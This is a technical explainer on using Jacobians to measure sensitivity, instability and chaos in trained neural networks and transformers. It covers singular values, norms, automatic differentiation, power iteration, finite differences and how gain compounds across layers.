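# Jacobian sensitivity as a test for instability and chaos in trained models

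## The Jacobian of a trained model

The Jacobian of a trained model is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at one input. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes, and together the entries describe how the model responds to any small enough change in its input. Engineers and physicists study nonlinear systems by approximating them near a given state with the Jacobian and checking whether small disturbances grow or shrink. Machine learning researchers apply the same method to neural networks, partly for safety. A network is easy to attack if an invisible change to a photograph changes the label it assigns. It can also be unreliable because it barely reacts to changes that should matter.

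The basic quantity is the *gain*: the size of the output change divided by the size of the small input change that caused it.

### Where a map starts and ends

A neural network is a long chain of simple functions with parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Any stretch of the chain is a function with its own Jacobian, so anyone who reports a sensitivity has to choose where the stretch starts and ends. A *learned map* is any such stretch, from an input or internal layer to a later layer or output. For an image classifier, the natural start is the pixels. For a language model, the earliest usable start is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each piece of text inside the model, because a derivative requires continuous input and text has no intermediate values between "cat" and "dog". An internal activation, the numbers that a middle layer passes on, works equally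 well.

The measured sensitivity can depend entirely on the choice of end point. A classifier produces a score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a tiny change to the input raises every score by 50, the map to the scores has a very large gain in that direction, but the map to the probabilities has zero gain because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured Jacobians across thousands of image classifiers and found that the probability Jacobian predicted performance on unseen images better than the score Jacobian did.

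### The parts of a transformer

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding vector for each. Each token position then carries one vector from layer to layer, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this picture standard. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

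In most recent models, each block also normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a standard length before using it. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in full.

Each block adds its output F(x) to the residual stream, taking it from x to x + F(x). The Jacobian of that step is I + J_F, where I is the identity matrix and J_F is the Jacobian of F. A small change to x that does not affect F(x) therefore passes through with a gain of exactly 1. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes one such change that arises in every block, a change in the length of x. Normalization removes it, so F(x) stays the same, but the identity path still carries the change forward.

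In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the Jacobian from one position's vector to another's has about 17 million entries. The Jacobian for all positions of a 1,000-token prompt would have about 17 trillion. Researchers often compute the Jacobian only for chosen pairs of positions, or use methods that never build the matrix. For instance, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses Jacobians from a middle layer at one token to the final layer at later tokens, in four open models.

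### The first-order formula

Write x for the values at the start of a learned map f, and d for a small change to them. Then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J(x)d.

For a model f with n inputs and m outputs, the Jacobian J(x) is an m × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂f_i/∂x_j. The error in the approximation f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J(x)d shrinks with the square of the size of d, so halving d cuts the error to about a quarter. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) starts from this expansion to argue that the Jacobian governs the stability of a prediction when perturbations are small enough. How small they must be depends on how sharply the function curves. On real hardware they can also be too small, because rounding error outweighs the response to extremely small perturbations, as *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports for Llama 3.1 8B.

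A model's Jacobian J(x) changes with the input x, but some methods average Jacobians over many inputs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic averaged them over token positions and a thousand prompts to find which words an internal activation generally disposes a model to produce. That is a sensible goal, but averaging is a poor way to look for instability because large effects can cancel. If a small change to the input moves some output by +100 times its size on half the prompts and by −100 times on the other half, the average is zero. Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of averaged Jacobians in their four models differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

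### Singular values and two norms

The gain depends on direction. To describe all directions at once, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which picks out a special set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, and so on. The Jacobian sends each of them to its own output direction, and those output directions are perpendicular too. The gain along v_k is the *singular value* σ_k, and by convention σ₁ is the largest. Any nudge is a mixture of these *singular directions*, with some amount a_k of each, and Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, give the size of the resulting output change:

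‖Jd‖ = √(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + …).

The nudge grows along directions where σ is above 1 and shrinks along those where it is below 1. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) applies this decomposition to an averaged Jacobian to sort directions in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, into "live" ones, which strongly affect later layers, and "quiet" ones.

Two summaries of the singular values recur throughout the literature. The *spectral norm*, σ₁, is the worst-case gain for an infinitesimal change in the input. The *Frobenius norm*, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J, or equivalently of all squared singular values. Novak and colleagues interpret it by adding independent random noise of variance ε to each of the n inputs. The expected squared change in the output is then ε‖J‖_F², and the expected squared size of the noise is nε, so the root-mean-square gain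 in a random direction is ‖J‖_F/√n.

The determinant of a square matrix gives the factor by which it scales volume, but it does not measure sensitivity. For example, the matrix diag(100, 0.01) multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and the second by 0.01. Its determinant is 100 × 0.01 = 1, the same as the identity matrix's, because the two factors cancel. Yet it turns a nudge of 0.01 along the first axis into a change of size 1. The Jacobian of a classifier that takes 784 pixels to 10 scores has no determinant, because it is not square.

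### Worst-case and random directions

In high dimensions, the simple stability test of adding random noise and measuring the change in output can almost completely miss a direction in which the model is highly sensitive. Suppose the Jacobian from a 4,096-dimensional activation has one singular value of 100 and all the others are 0. Its spectral and Frobenius norms are both 100. A random unit vector has a root-mean-square component of 1/√4,096 = 1/64 along the sensitive direction, so the root-mean-square gain is only 100/64 ≈ 1.56. Repeating the test with fresh noise hardly helps, because fewer than one random direction in a billion would show a gain above 10.

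Measuring the gain on random noise gives an upper bound on the worst-case gain. The Jacobian's spectral norm cannot exceed its Frobenius norm, so the worst-case gain is at most √n times the root-mean-square gain, where n is the input dimension. With n = 4,096, the gain an attacker finds could be up to 64 times the gain a tester measures.

The same square root appears in classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that when the boundary between two labels is flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest label-changing perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. Their estimates matched experiments on deep image networks. They also showed that the factor falls to √(d/m) for an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions. An attacker with access to 1% of the dimensions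 therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times the smallest one, which is still far smaller than the random noise needed.

Rothauge and colleagues compared how random and adversarial perturbations of equal size changed as they passed through image classifiers trained on small photographs. Adversarial perturbations are ones that an algorithm builds to cause a wrong label. Both kinds mostly grew through the first two of the network's three stages. In the last stage, the random ones shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end, where they had lined up with the direction of the largest singular value.

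Trained language models seem closer to the extreme 4,096-dimensional example than one might guess. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied together the Jacobians of all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The product had an effective rank, a count of how many directions carry most of the squared gain, of 6.7 out of 4,096. By their definition of effective rank, the product's worst-case gain is at least about 25 times its root-mean-square gain.

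The choice between the two figures depends on where the perturbation comes from. Unstructured sensor noise resembles the random case, while an attacker searches for the worst case. Ordinary changes of wording are harder to classify because their directions are neither random nor chosen to do harm.

### Absolute and relative gain

So far, gain has meant *absolute* gain, the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input. *Relative* gain is the percentage by which the output changes when the input changes by 1% of its own size. It equals the absolute gain multiplied by ‖x‖/‖f(x)‖, the size of the input over the size of the output. Budzinskiy and colleagues work with the worst-case relative gain, which numerical analysts call the condition number.

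The two can differ greatly. If the whole map is diag(100, 0.01), the input (1, 0) gives the output (100, 0), and the worst-case relative gain there is 1. The input (0, 1) gives only (0, 0.01), so a 1% nudge along the first axis changes the output by 100 times its own size. The relative gain there is 10,000, though the Jacobian is the same at both points. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) measures a matrix's relative sensitivity by the worst-case relative gain over all inputs, which for an invertible matrix is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

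In transformers, the gap between absolute and relative gain grows with depth. The 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reported that the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers. Over all 48, the norm grows by a factor of about 8. A perturbation that passes through them with an absolute gain of 1 therefore ends up about an eighth as large, relative to the residual stream, as it was at the start.

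Normalization has the same effect in a purer form. The common version, RMSNorm, essentially divides a vector by its length. Leaving aside its learned scaling factors, its Jacobian is

(1/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

so its absolute gain is at most 1/‖x‖: a tenth for a vector of length 10, a thousandth for one of length 1,000. Its worst-case relative gain is 1 in both cases. A researcher who reads only absolute gains will conclude that long vectors make the model more stable, when all that has changed is the scale.

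The Jacobian norm also depends on the units of the inputs. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that multiplying a variable by k divides the Jacobian norm with respect to it by k. The same classifier therefore looks 255 times as sensitive when its pixels run from 0 to 1 as when they run from 0 to 255. Relative gain removes this dependence when every input is rescaled by the same factor, but not when only some are. Shu and Zhu proposed a measure based on how far the predicted probabilities move, which stays the same under any smooth change of units.

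Measured sensitivity also depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a vector. Everything above used Euclidean length. One could instead take the largest single entry, which makes sense for images if an attacker must keep the change to each pixel below what people notice. The two can give very different results. At a vector with one entry of 64 and 4,095 entries of 1, RMSNorm's worst-case relative gain is 1 in Euclidean length but about 32 by the largest-entry rule, according to the formula in Budzinskiy and colleagues. Both figures are correct, but there is some reason to prefer Euclidean length inside the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one can rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour, and rotation preserves Euclidean lengths and singular values but not the largest entry.

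### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who finds a high value in a Jacobian still has to establish whether the gain is large, whether it compounds, and whether it affects the model's behaviour.

Judging whether the gain is large requires specifying the start point, end point, units and norm, and choosing between worst-case and random directions.

Whether a nudge keeps growing depends on the steps that follow. A hundred steps that each stretch the same nudge by a factor of 1.1 multiply it by almost 14,000. If one step stretches a nudge by a factor of 100 and the next seven each halve it, the nudge ends up smaller than it began. Claims about chaos concern repeated growth, which Lyapunov exponents measure as an average rate over many steps.

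The gain alone does not determine how easily a model's answer changes, because a label or a chosen word changes only when one score overtakes another. If the gap between the top two scores is 10 and a nudge can close it with a gain of 100, a nudge of size 0.1 is enough. Dividing all the scores by 100 reduces the gain to 1 and the gap to 0.1, so the same nudge still flips the answer. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the gain either. Hoffman and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, some with a penalty on the Jacobian. The average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian was 32.9 without the penalty and 1.1 with it, while accuracy on clean test images was 98.9% and 99.0%. The difference showed up only on corrupted images, where the penalized networks held up significantly better against both random noise and deliberate attacks.

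## How the derivatives are computed

Automatic differentiation computes how a small change in a model's input affects its output, with no error beyond rounding. It takes a few times as much computation as running the model and doesn't require writing out the Jacobian. A model's code is a long sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, and the software library has a formula for the derivative of each. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole sequence is the product of the Jacobians of its steps, and the library can multiply them starting from either end.

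### Forward and reverse mode

Suppose a function computes a = x₁x₂ and returns y₁ = a² and y₂ = a + x₁. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, a is 6 and the outputs are 36 and 8.

*Forward mode* starts with a small change to the input and tracks its effect through the code alongside the ordinary values. If x₁ alone moves, a changes at a rate of x₂ = 3, y₁ at a rate of 2a × 3 = 36, and y₂ at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4. The pair (36, 4) is the first column of the Jacobian. For a general input direction v, one forward-mode pass returns the *Jacobian-vector product* Jv.

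*Reverse mode* starts at an output and works backwards. The derivative of y₁ with respect to a is 2a = 12, so its derivative with respect to x₁ is 12 × 3 = 36 and with respect to x₂ it is 12 × 2 = 24. The pair (36, 24) is the first row of the Jacobian. For a general weighting w of the outputs, one pass returns the *vector-Jacobian product* wᵀJ, or equivalently Jᵀw. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, is reverse mode applied to the loss. Because the loss is a single number, one pass gives its derivatives with respect to all the parameters, even when there are billions of them.

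According to the documentation of JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, computing either product takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the function alone. The modes differ more in memory. Forward mode can discard each intermediate value once the next step has used it, so its memory use does not grow with the depth of the computation. Reverse mode needs those values in the reverse of the order in which the model produces them, so it has to store them, and its memory use grows with depth.

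### Why nobody stores the full matrix

Building an m × n Jacobian takes n forward-mode passes, one per column, or m reverse-mode passes, one per row. Batching the passes saves time. In one small JAX example, it cut the time for 128 vector-Jacobian products from 70.5 milliseconds to 3.46 milliseconds. However, batching does not reduce the space needed to store the Jacobian. For a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, the 17 trillion entries would fill 67 terabytes at four bytes each. Nearly half of them are zero because a token cannot affect the positions before it, but the rest would still fill more than 33 terabytes. The number of entries grows with the square of the prompt length, so a 100,000-token prompt would need 10,000 times as much space.

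Keeping only the output at the last token cuts the 67 terabytes to 67 gigabytes. The size then grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so long prompts are still awkward. Memory can also be a problem for much smaller models. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) reports that the Jacobians of a convolutional network, a type common in image processing, took up 16 gigabytes for a batch of only ten inputs.

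### Power iteration

The spectral norm needs only the two products. *Learning Cocoercive Conservative Denoisers via Helmholtz Decomposition for Poisson Inverse Problems* (2025) uses the standard method, power iteration, on networks that remove noise from images:

1. Draw a random input direction v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute p = Jv with a Jacobian-vector product.
3. Compute q = Jᵀp with a vector-Jacobian product.
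4. Replace v with q/‖q‖, which has length 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ‖Jv‖ settles. That length is the estimate of σ₁, and v is the estimate of the most sensitive direction.

This works because v is a mixture of the singular directions, with an amount a_k of each, and the amounts with larger singular values grow faster. The Jacobian multiplies a_k by σ_k and the transpose multiplies it by σ_k again, so t rounds multiply it by σ_k^(2t). If σ₁ is 10 and σ₂ is 5, each round multiplies the ratio a₁/a₂ by 4, and five rounds multiply it by 1,024.

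Apart from rounding error, the estimate can't be too high, because no vector of length 1 has a gain above σ₁, but it can easily be too low. Suppose a Jacobian with 4,096 inputs has one singular value of 100 and 4,095 of 90. A typical random start has only 1/4,096 of its squared length along the top direction, and each round multiplies the ratio of that part to the rest by (100/90)⁴, or about 1.5. After five rounds the estimate is 90.02, less than 0.01 above the previous round's, so anyone waiting for it to settle would stop there. The top direction holds half the squared length only after about 20 rounds, and the estimate reaches 99.9 after about 30.

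If only two or three singular values are clustered at the top, the estimate of σ₁ is less affected, because any mixture of their directions has nearly the right gain. But the estimated direction is unreliable, and a second run from another random start may return a quite different one.

Power iteration becomes even less reliable if the matrix changes between rounds. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes a method that saves compute during training by running one round per batch of data and carrying the vector over to the next. This works as long as the leading direction moves slowly. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and found that this condition failed. The top eigenvalues formed a cluster that changed order at every training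 step, and power iteration could underestimate the largest.

### Several directions at once

A block version finds the top k directions together. It starts with k random perpendicular vectors. In each round, it applies steps 2 and 3 to every vector, makes the results perpendicular again by subtracting from each vector its components along the earlier ones, and rescales them to length 1. Without the subtraction, all k vectors would drift towards the same top direction. After the last round, the vectors span roughly the right space, but each may be a mixture of the true singular directions. To separate these directions, the method stacks the k products Jv side by side into a thin matrix and computes its singular value decomposition.

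The block also helps when a few of the largest singular values are nearly equal. How fast it finds the top direction depends on the ratio of σ₁ to σ_(k+1), the first value outside the block. Five nearly equal values at the top therefore don't slow down a block of eight, but a block that size would not help with the 4,095 values of 90.

The choice of block size k depends on how many directions carry the model's sensitivity. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured this for the sensitivity of next-token probabilities to the residual stream in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median effective number of directions ranged from 23 in Qwen-2.5-7B to 47 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 1% of the dimensions. The number was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. A block of five finds the most sensitive directions in such a model but misses a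 good part of the total sensitivity.

### When forward mode is missing

Power iteration needs both Jv and Jᵀw, but some software supplies only Jᵀw. In PyTorch, for example, a custom operation needs a separate rule for forward mode, which computes Jv, and the programmer may not have written one. Townsend's *A new trick* (2017) shows how to get Jv from two reverse passes.

The first pass computes g(w) = Jᵀw. With the input x fixed, g is linear in w, so its Jacobian with respect to w is the constant matrix Jᵀ. The second pass applies reverse mode to g, with v as the weighting, and gives vᵀJᵀ, which is Jv written as a row. This result doesn't depend on w, so w can be any placeholder value. Townsend tried this method on three nested sine functions and got the same numbers as forward mode.

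This method, usually called double backpropagation, is often slower than true forward mode, and PyTorch's documentation recommends forward mode where both are available. It also requires every operation's backward pass to be differentiable, which is not always the case in hand-optimized code.

### Estimating the Frobenius norm from random vectors

For the Frobenius norm, a few random products are enough. Let w be a random vector of length 1 in the m-dimensional output space, with every direction equally likely. One reverse pass gives wᵀJ, whose squared length is

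‖wᵀJ‖² = Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ(JJᵀ)ᵢⱼ.

Now average over w. The terms with i ≠ j vanish, because wᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the value of wⱼ. Each wᵢ² averages 1/m, because the m squares add up to 1 and all coordinates are alike. That leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of JJᵀ, divided by m. The sum of those entries is ‖J‖_F², so

‖J‖_F² = m × (average of ‖wᵀJ‖²).

The estimate is therefore m times the mean of ‖wᵀJ‖² over N random vectors. Hoffman and colleagues use it in their training penalty. One formula in their paper omits the factor m, but their algorithm includes it. The same argument works from the input side, using n‖Jv‖² and forward-mode differentiation.

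The error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Hoffman and colleagues proved that the typical relative error of a single sample is below √2 for any Jacobian, so with N samples it is below √(2/N), which is 14% for 100 samples and 1.4% for 10,000. These figures are for the squared norm, and the error in the norm itself is about half as large. An output with only ten scores does not need sampling, since ten reverse passes give the exact norm.

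The error is largest when the Jacobian has a single nonzero singular value, because the estimate then depends on how much of the random vector w falls along one direction. When the squared gain is spread evenly over r directions, and r is much smaller than m, Hoffman and colleagues' variance formula gives a relative error of about √(2/r) for one sample. For r = 47, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the error is 21% with one sample and under 7% with ten. Averaging over many inputs reduces it further, which is why Hoffman and colleagues could train with one random vector per input in batches of 100 and get nearly the same results as with the exact norm.

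### Finite differences

The oldest method is to nudge the input, run the model again and divide:

(f(x + εd) − f(x))/ε,

where f is a single output, d is a direction of length 1 and ε is the step size. Two errors pull in opposite directions. The function curves, so the slope over a step differs from the slope at the point by up to εM/2, where M is a bound on the second derivative along d. The computer also rounds each value of f by up to u|f|, where u is the rounding unit of the number format. The difference between two such values can be off by 2u|f|, and dividing by ε magnifies that. In total,

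error ≈ εM/2 + 2u|f|/ε.

The sum is smallest at ε = 2√(u|f|/M), where the two terms are equal. In 32-bit single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With M = |f| = 1, the best step and its error are both about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A smaller step of 10⁻⁶ is much worse, with an error of up to 0.12. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, u is about 0.004. The best step and its error are then both 0.125, and that error is too large to be useful if the derivative is near 1.

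Stepping in both directions, with (f(x + εd) − f(x − εd))/2ε, cancels the leading effect of curvature. In single precision, if the third derivative is also at most 1, the best error falls to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, at a step near 0.006. *Forward and Reverse Automatic Differentiation In A Nutshell* derives another variant, which takes a step h in the imaginary direction and divides the imaginary part of f(x + ih) by h. This avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers, so h can be tiny. But it works only for functions that extend smoothly to complex numbers, and many networks contain operations that do not.

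These figures make finite differences look more accurate than they are, because they assume that the computer rounds only the final result, while a real model rounds at every layer. Finite differences also approximate only Jv. The power iteration needs Jᵀw as well, and finite differences can supply that only by perturbing every input coordinate in turn.

Even so, the method works on a model that an outsider can run but not differentiate, and it gives an independent check on differentiation code. Larger steps also show how far the first-order formula holds. Shafran and Geva used the Jacobian to predict how much a nudge to an internal activation would change the next-token probabilities, then applied nudges of 14 sizes, from 0.3 to 128, along 64 random directions. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another.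 The predictions closely tracked the measured changes, but random directions mostly miss the sensitive ones, where the formula may fail at much smaller step sizes.

### Kinks and discrete choices

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), whose slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. It has no derivative at 0, so software has to assign one, and PyTorch uses 0. This can give a wrong derivative even for a smooth function. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation with this convention returns 0 at x = 0.

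A ReLU has no derivative at zero, but its input is rarely exactly zero, so this rarely matters, and *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* gives a formal defense of automatic differentiation in such cases. The bigger difficulty is that a Jacobian computed at one point may be badly wrong just past the nearest kink, where a ReLU switches on or off. Up to that kink the Jacobian is exact, because a plain ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant while the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs stays fixed. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) uses this linearity to run power iteration by passing a vector v through the network with every bias removed and every ReLU fixed in its current on or off state.

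Finite differences average the slope across the same kinks. At x = −0.0001 the slope of the ReLU is 0, but a step of 0.0005 crosses the kink and gives an estimate of 0.8. The error formula does not apply here, since the slope jumps and no bound M exists. When the two methods disagree like this, both are correct, but the Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal nudge and the finite difference describes the effect of a nudge the size of the step.

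Choosing a token is a more serious obstacle to computing derivatives. A language model generates text by picking a token from its output probabilities and feeding it back in. If it always picks the top-scoring token, the derivative of the choice is 0 except at an exact tie, where the choice jumps. This 0 does not mean the model is stable, because a small change that does alter the choice can change everything the model writes afterwards. If the model samples at random, the choice also depends on the random number drawn, and the selected token is still discrete.

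One way around this is to differentiate only as far as the scores. Another is to hold the text fixed and differentiate later scores with respect to earlier activations, which leaves out any influence that passes through the choice of words. Farid also describes a continuous substitute that feeds back the probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings. This substitute is differentiable throughout, but its derivatives describe a different system from the original. In models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, the derivative similarly covers only the subnetworks in use and ignores the possibility of switching to others.

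### The detached Jacobian

A matrix that reproduces a model's output exactly can still be an inaccurate measure of the model's sensitivity. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) constructs such a matrix, the "detached" Jacobian, to help interpret how a model arrives at a prediction.

In many open models, each operation has the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Golden freezes A at its value from an ordinary run and treats it as a constant when differentiating. In normalization, the frozen part is the division by the vector's length. In attention, it is the weights that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one. In the feedforward network, it is the nonlinear factor of the activation function. Differentiating what remains gives one matrix per input token, and multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and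 summing the results reproduces the model's output vector. Golden reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision for models up to Qwen 3 14B, while the same calculation with the ordinary Jacobian gives a result far from the output.

The detached derivative is meant to reproduce a function's output at a given input, not to predict how the output changes when the input does. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the output is 9 and the true derivative is 6. Writing f as x times x and holding one factor fixed at 3 gives a detached derivative of 3. Multiplying by the input gives 9 for the detached derivative, which matches the output, and 18 for the true one. If x increases to 3.1, the output becomes 9.61. The true derivative predicts 9.6, while the detached one predicts 9.3.

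The same thing happens with normalization in a transformer. The detached Jacobian of x/‖x‖ is I/‖x‖, and applying it to x returns the correct output. The true Jacobian maps x to zero, because making x slightly longer doesn't change x/‖x‖. The detached Jacobian therefore gives the wrong result for how the output responds to that change.

Golden states that the equivalence holds only at the exact input. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), warns that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away. Its title could suggest that the map is linear around the input as well, but the later version calls it "pointwise" linear. Computing the full matrices for an eight-token prompt took on the order of 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B. For longer prompts, Golden used Lanczos iteration, a relative of power iteration that combines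 the vectors from every round. This method reached just over 400 tokens on an 80-gigabyte processor when computing only the top singular vector for each token.

For a study of instability, the most serious omission in the detached Jacobian is the effect of changes in the attention weights, which it holds fixed. Suppose an attention block gives equal weight to two earlier positions whose values, before weighting, are +100 and −100, so the output is 0. Raising the first position's attention score by 0.1 relative to the second's moves the output to about 5. The ordinary Jacobian includes this effect as a gain of 50 from the score to the output, while the detached Jacobian treats it as zero.

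## Gain across the layers of a network

A trained network usually amplifies small changes far less than the gains of its separate layers suggest. For a network with L layers, the chain rule gives

J = J_L J_(L−1) ⋯ J_1,

where J_ℓ is the Jacobian of layer ℓ at the values that the earlier layers produce for the given input. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, write out the factors for a plain ReLU network with random weights, to find when the product explodes or vanishes with depth. Each factor there is a weight matrix times a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, which marks the active ReLUs. In a transformer, each block contributes a factor I + J_F.

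No layer can stretch a nudge by more than its own largest singular value, so

σ₁(J) ≤ σ₁(J_L) × ⋯ × σ₁(J_1).

This inequality always holds, so it is useful for guarantees, but it is often a poor estimate. The two sides are equal only if each layer maps the input direction it amplifies most onto the one the next layer amplifies most. Suppose two layers act on 4,096 dimensions, and each stretches one direction by 10 and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The worst-case gain is 100 if the two directions coincide, but 10.8 if the cosine between them is 1/64, a typical value for two random directions. If 32 such layers stretch mutually perpendicular directions, the worst-case gain of the stack is 10, while the product of the layers' gains is 10³².

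Multiplying the layers' Jacobians can also produce large gains when the layers look harmless individually. In the image classifiers that Rothauge and colleagues studied, a typical layer had many singular values equal to 1 because of the identity path. Each stage, a chain of 9 or 18 such layers, had no such cluster at 1 and had a few very large singular values.

### Growth before decay

Eigenvalues might seem a better guide to what happens over many steps. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If every eigenvalue of a matrix is below 1 in size, applying the matrix enough times shrinks any nudge towards zero. The nudge can still grow a great deal first. Take

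A = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]],

where the inner brackets are the rows. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but the singular values are 10.08 and 0.08. The nudge (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.9) after one step, (18, 0.81) after two and (24.3, 0.73) after three. The second coordinate loses a tenth of its size at every step, but every step also adds ten times its current value to the first coordinate. After k steps, the combined matrix is

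A^k = [[0.9^k, 10k × 0.9^(k−1)], [0, 0.9^k]].

The upper-right entry peaks at 38.7, at steps 9 and 10, and then decays. The worst-case gain doesn't fall below 1 until step 63.

The eigenvalues suggest steady decay, while multiplying the worst-case gains of ten steps gives about 11 billion, so neither predicts this result. The true gain is much lower than 11 billion because A amplifies a nudge most along the second axis, but the amplified nudge then lies almost entirely along the first axis, where the next step multiplies it by only 0.9.

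A matrix is *normal* if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Its singular values are then the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so a normal matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0.9 never amplifies anything. A is *non-normal* because its only eigenvectors lie along the first axis. Changing the lower 0.9 to 0.8 adds a second eigenvector direction only about 0.6 degrees from the first. Temporary amplification by a non-normal matrix such as A is called *transient growth*.

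Transient growth matters in a network because the number of layers is finite, so the output can come before the growth has decayed. A 12-layer model built from copies of A would produce its output near the peak of the growth. Real layers also differ from one another, so the eigenvalues of individual layers don't determine even long-run growth. The matrices [[0, 10], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [10, 0]] have only 0 as an eigenvalue, and applying either one twice turns any vector into zero. Applied alternately, they multiply a nudge along one of the axes by 100 every two steps.

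### What training does to layer gains

Farid measured how the gap between the layers' gains and the network's gain changes during training, using Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). The experiment covered eleven checkpoints of the 6-layer, 70-million-parameter model and six of the 12-layer, 160-million-parameter model. For eight prompts of 16 tokens each, Farid ran power iteration on the Jacobian of every layer and of the whole stack, treating the residual streams at all 16 positions as one vector.

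Training made the layers much more sensitive. Farid reports the logarithm of each layer's worst-case gain, minus the growth in the length of the residual stream. Converted back from logarithms, these values show that the average relative gain of a layer rose from about 2.1 to 10 in the 70M model and from about 1.8 to 8.8 in the 160M model.

The gain of the whole stack rose far less than it would have if every layer's gain had risen ten-fold. In the 160M model, Farid reports that the average gain per layer rose from 0.45 to 0.58 on the logarithmic scale. Over 12 layers, this raises the absolute gain from about 220 to about 1,050. In the 70M model, the absolute gain rose from about 185 to roughly 1,000. Some of this increase may come from growth in the length of the residual vectors, which Farid did not subtract here.

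Farid compares the layers with the stack by dividing the logarithm of the stack's gain by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' gains. The ratio, κ, is 1 if the direction each layer amplifies most comes out aligned with the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. κ fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the 70M model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the 160M model. At the last checkpoint of the 160M model, the product of the layers' gains is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, while the stack's actual gain is about 1,000.

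Farid plausibly reads the fall in κ as a loss of alignment between consecutive layers. But κ is a ratio of logarithms rather than an angle, so it can fall while the directions stay the same. If one layer is diag(3, 2) and the next is diag(2, 3), κ is 0.82. Replacing each 3 with 10 lowers it to 0.65, though the most sensitive directions are perpendicular in both cases. The experiment establishes that the product of layer gains became a worse estimate during training, but it is weaker evidence that the directions moved apart.

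### Do the sensitive directions line up?

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the 64 directions of each layer's amplified output and the 64 input directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. A score of 1 means the two sets span the same subspace, and unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.016. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.016. OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 0.016 before training to 0.032 at the end of pretraining. The fall in κ in Pythia may therefore be due more to growing layer gains than to directions becoming less aligned, though the models and measurements differ.

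Evidence from more than 30 language models seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found that the singular directions of different layers become more alike during training, including in Pythia 6.9B and 12B. Models with stronger coupling between layers also scored higher on benchmarks.

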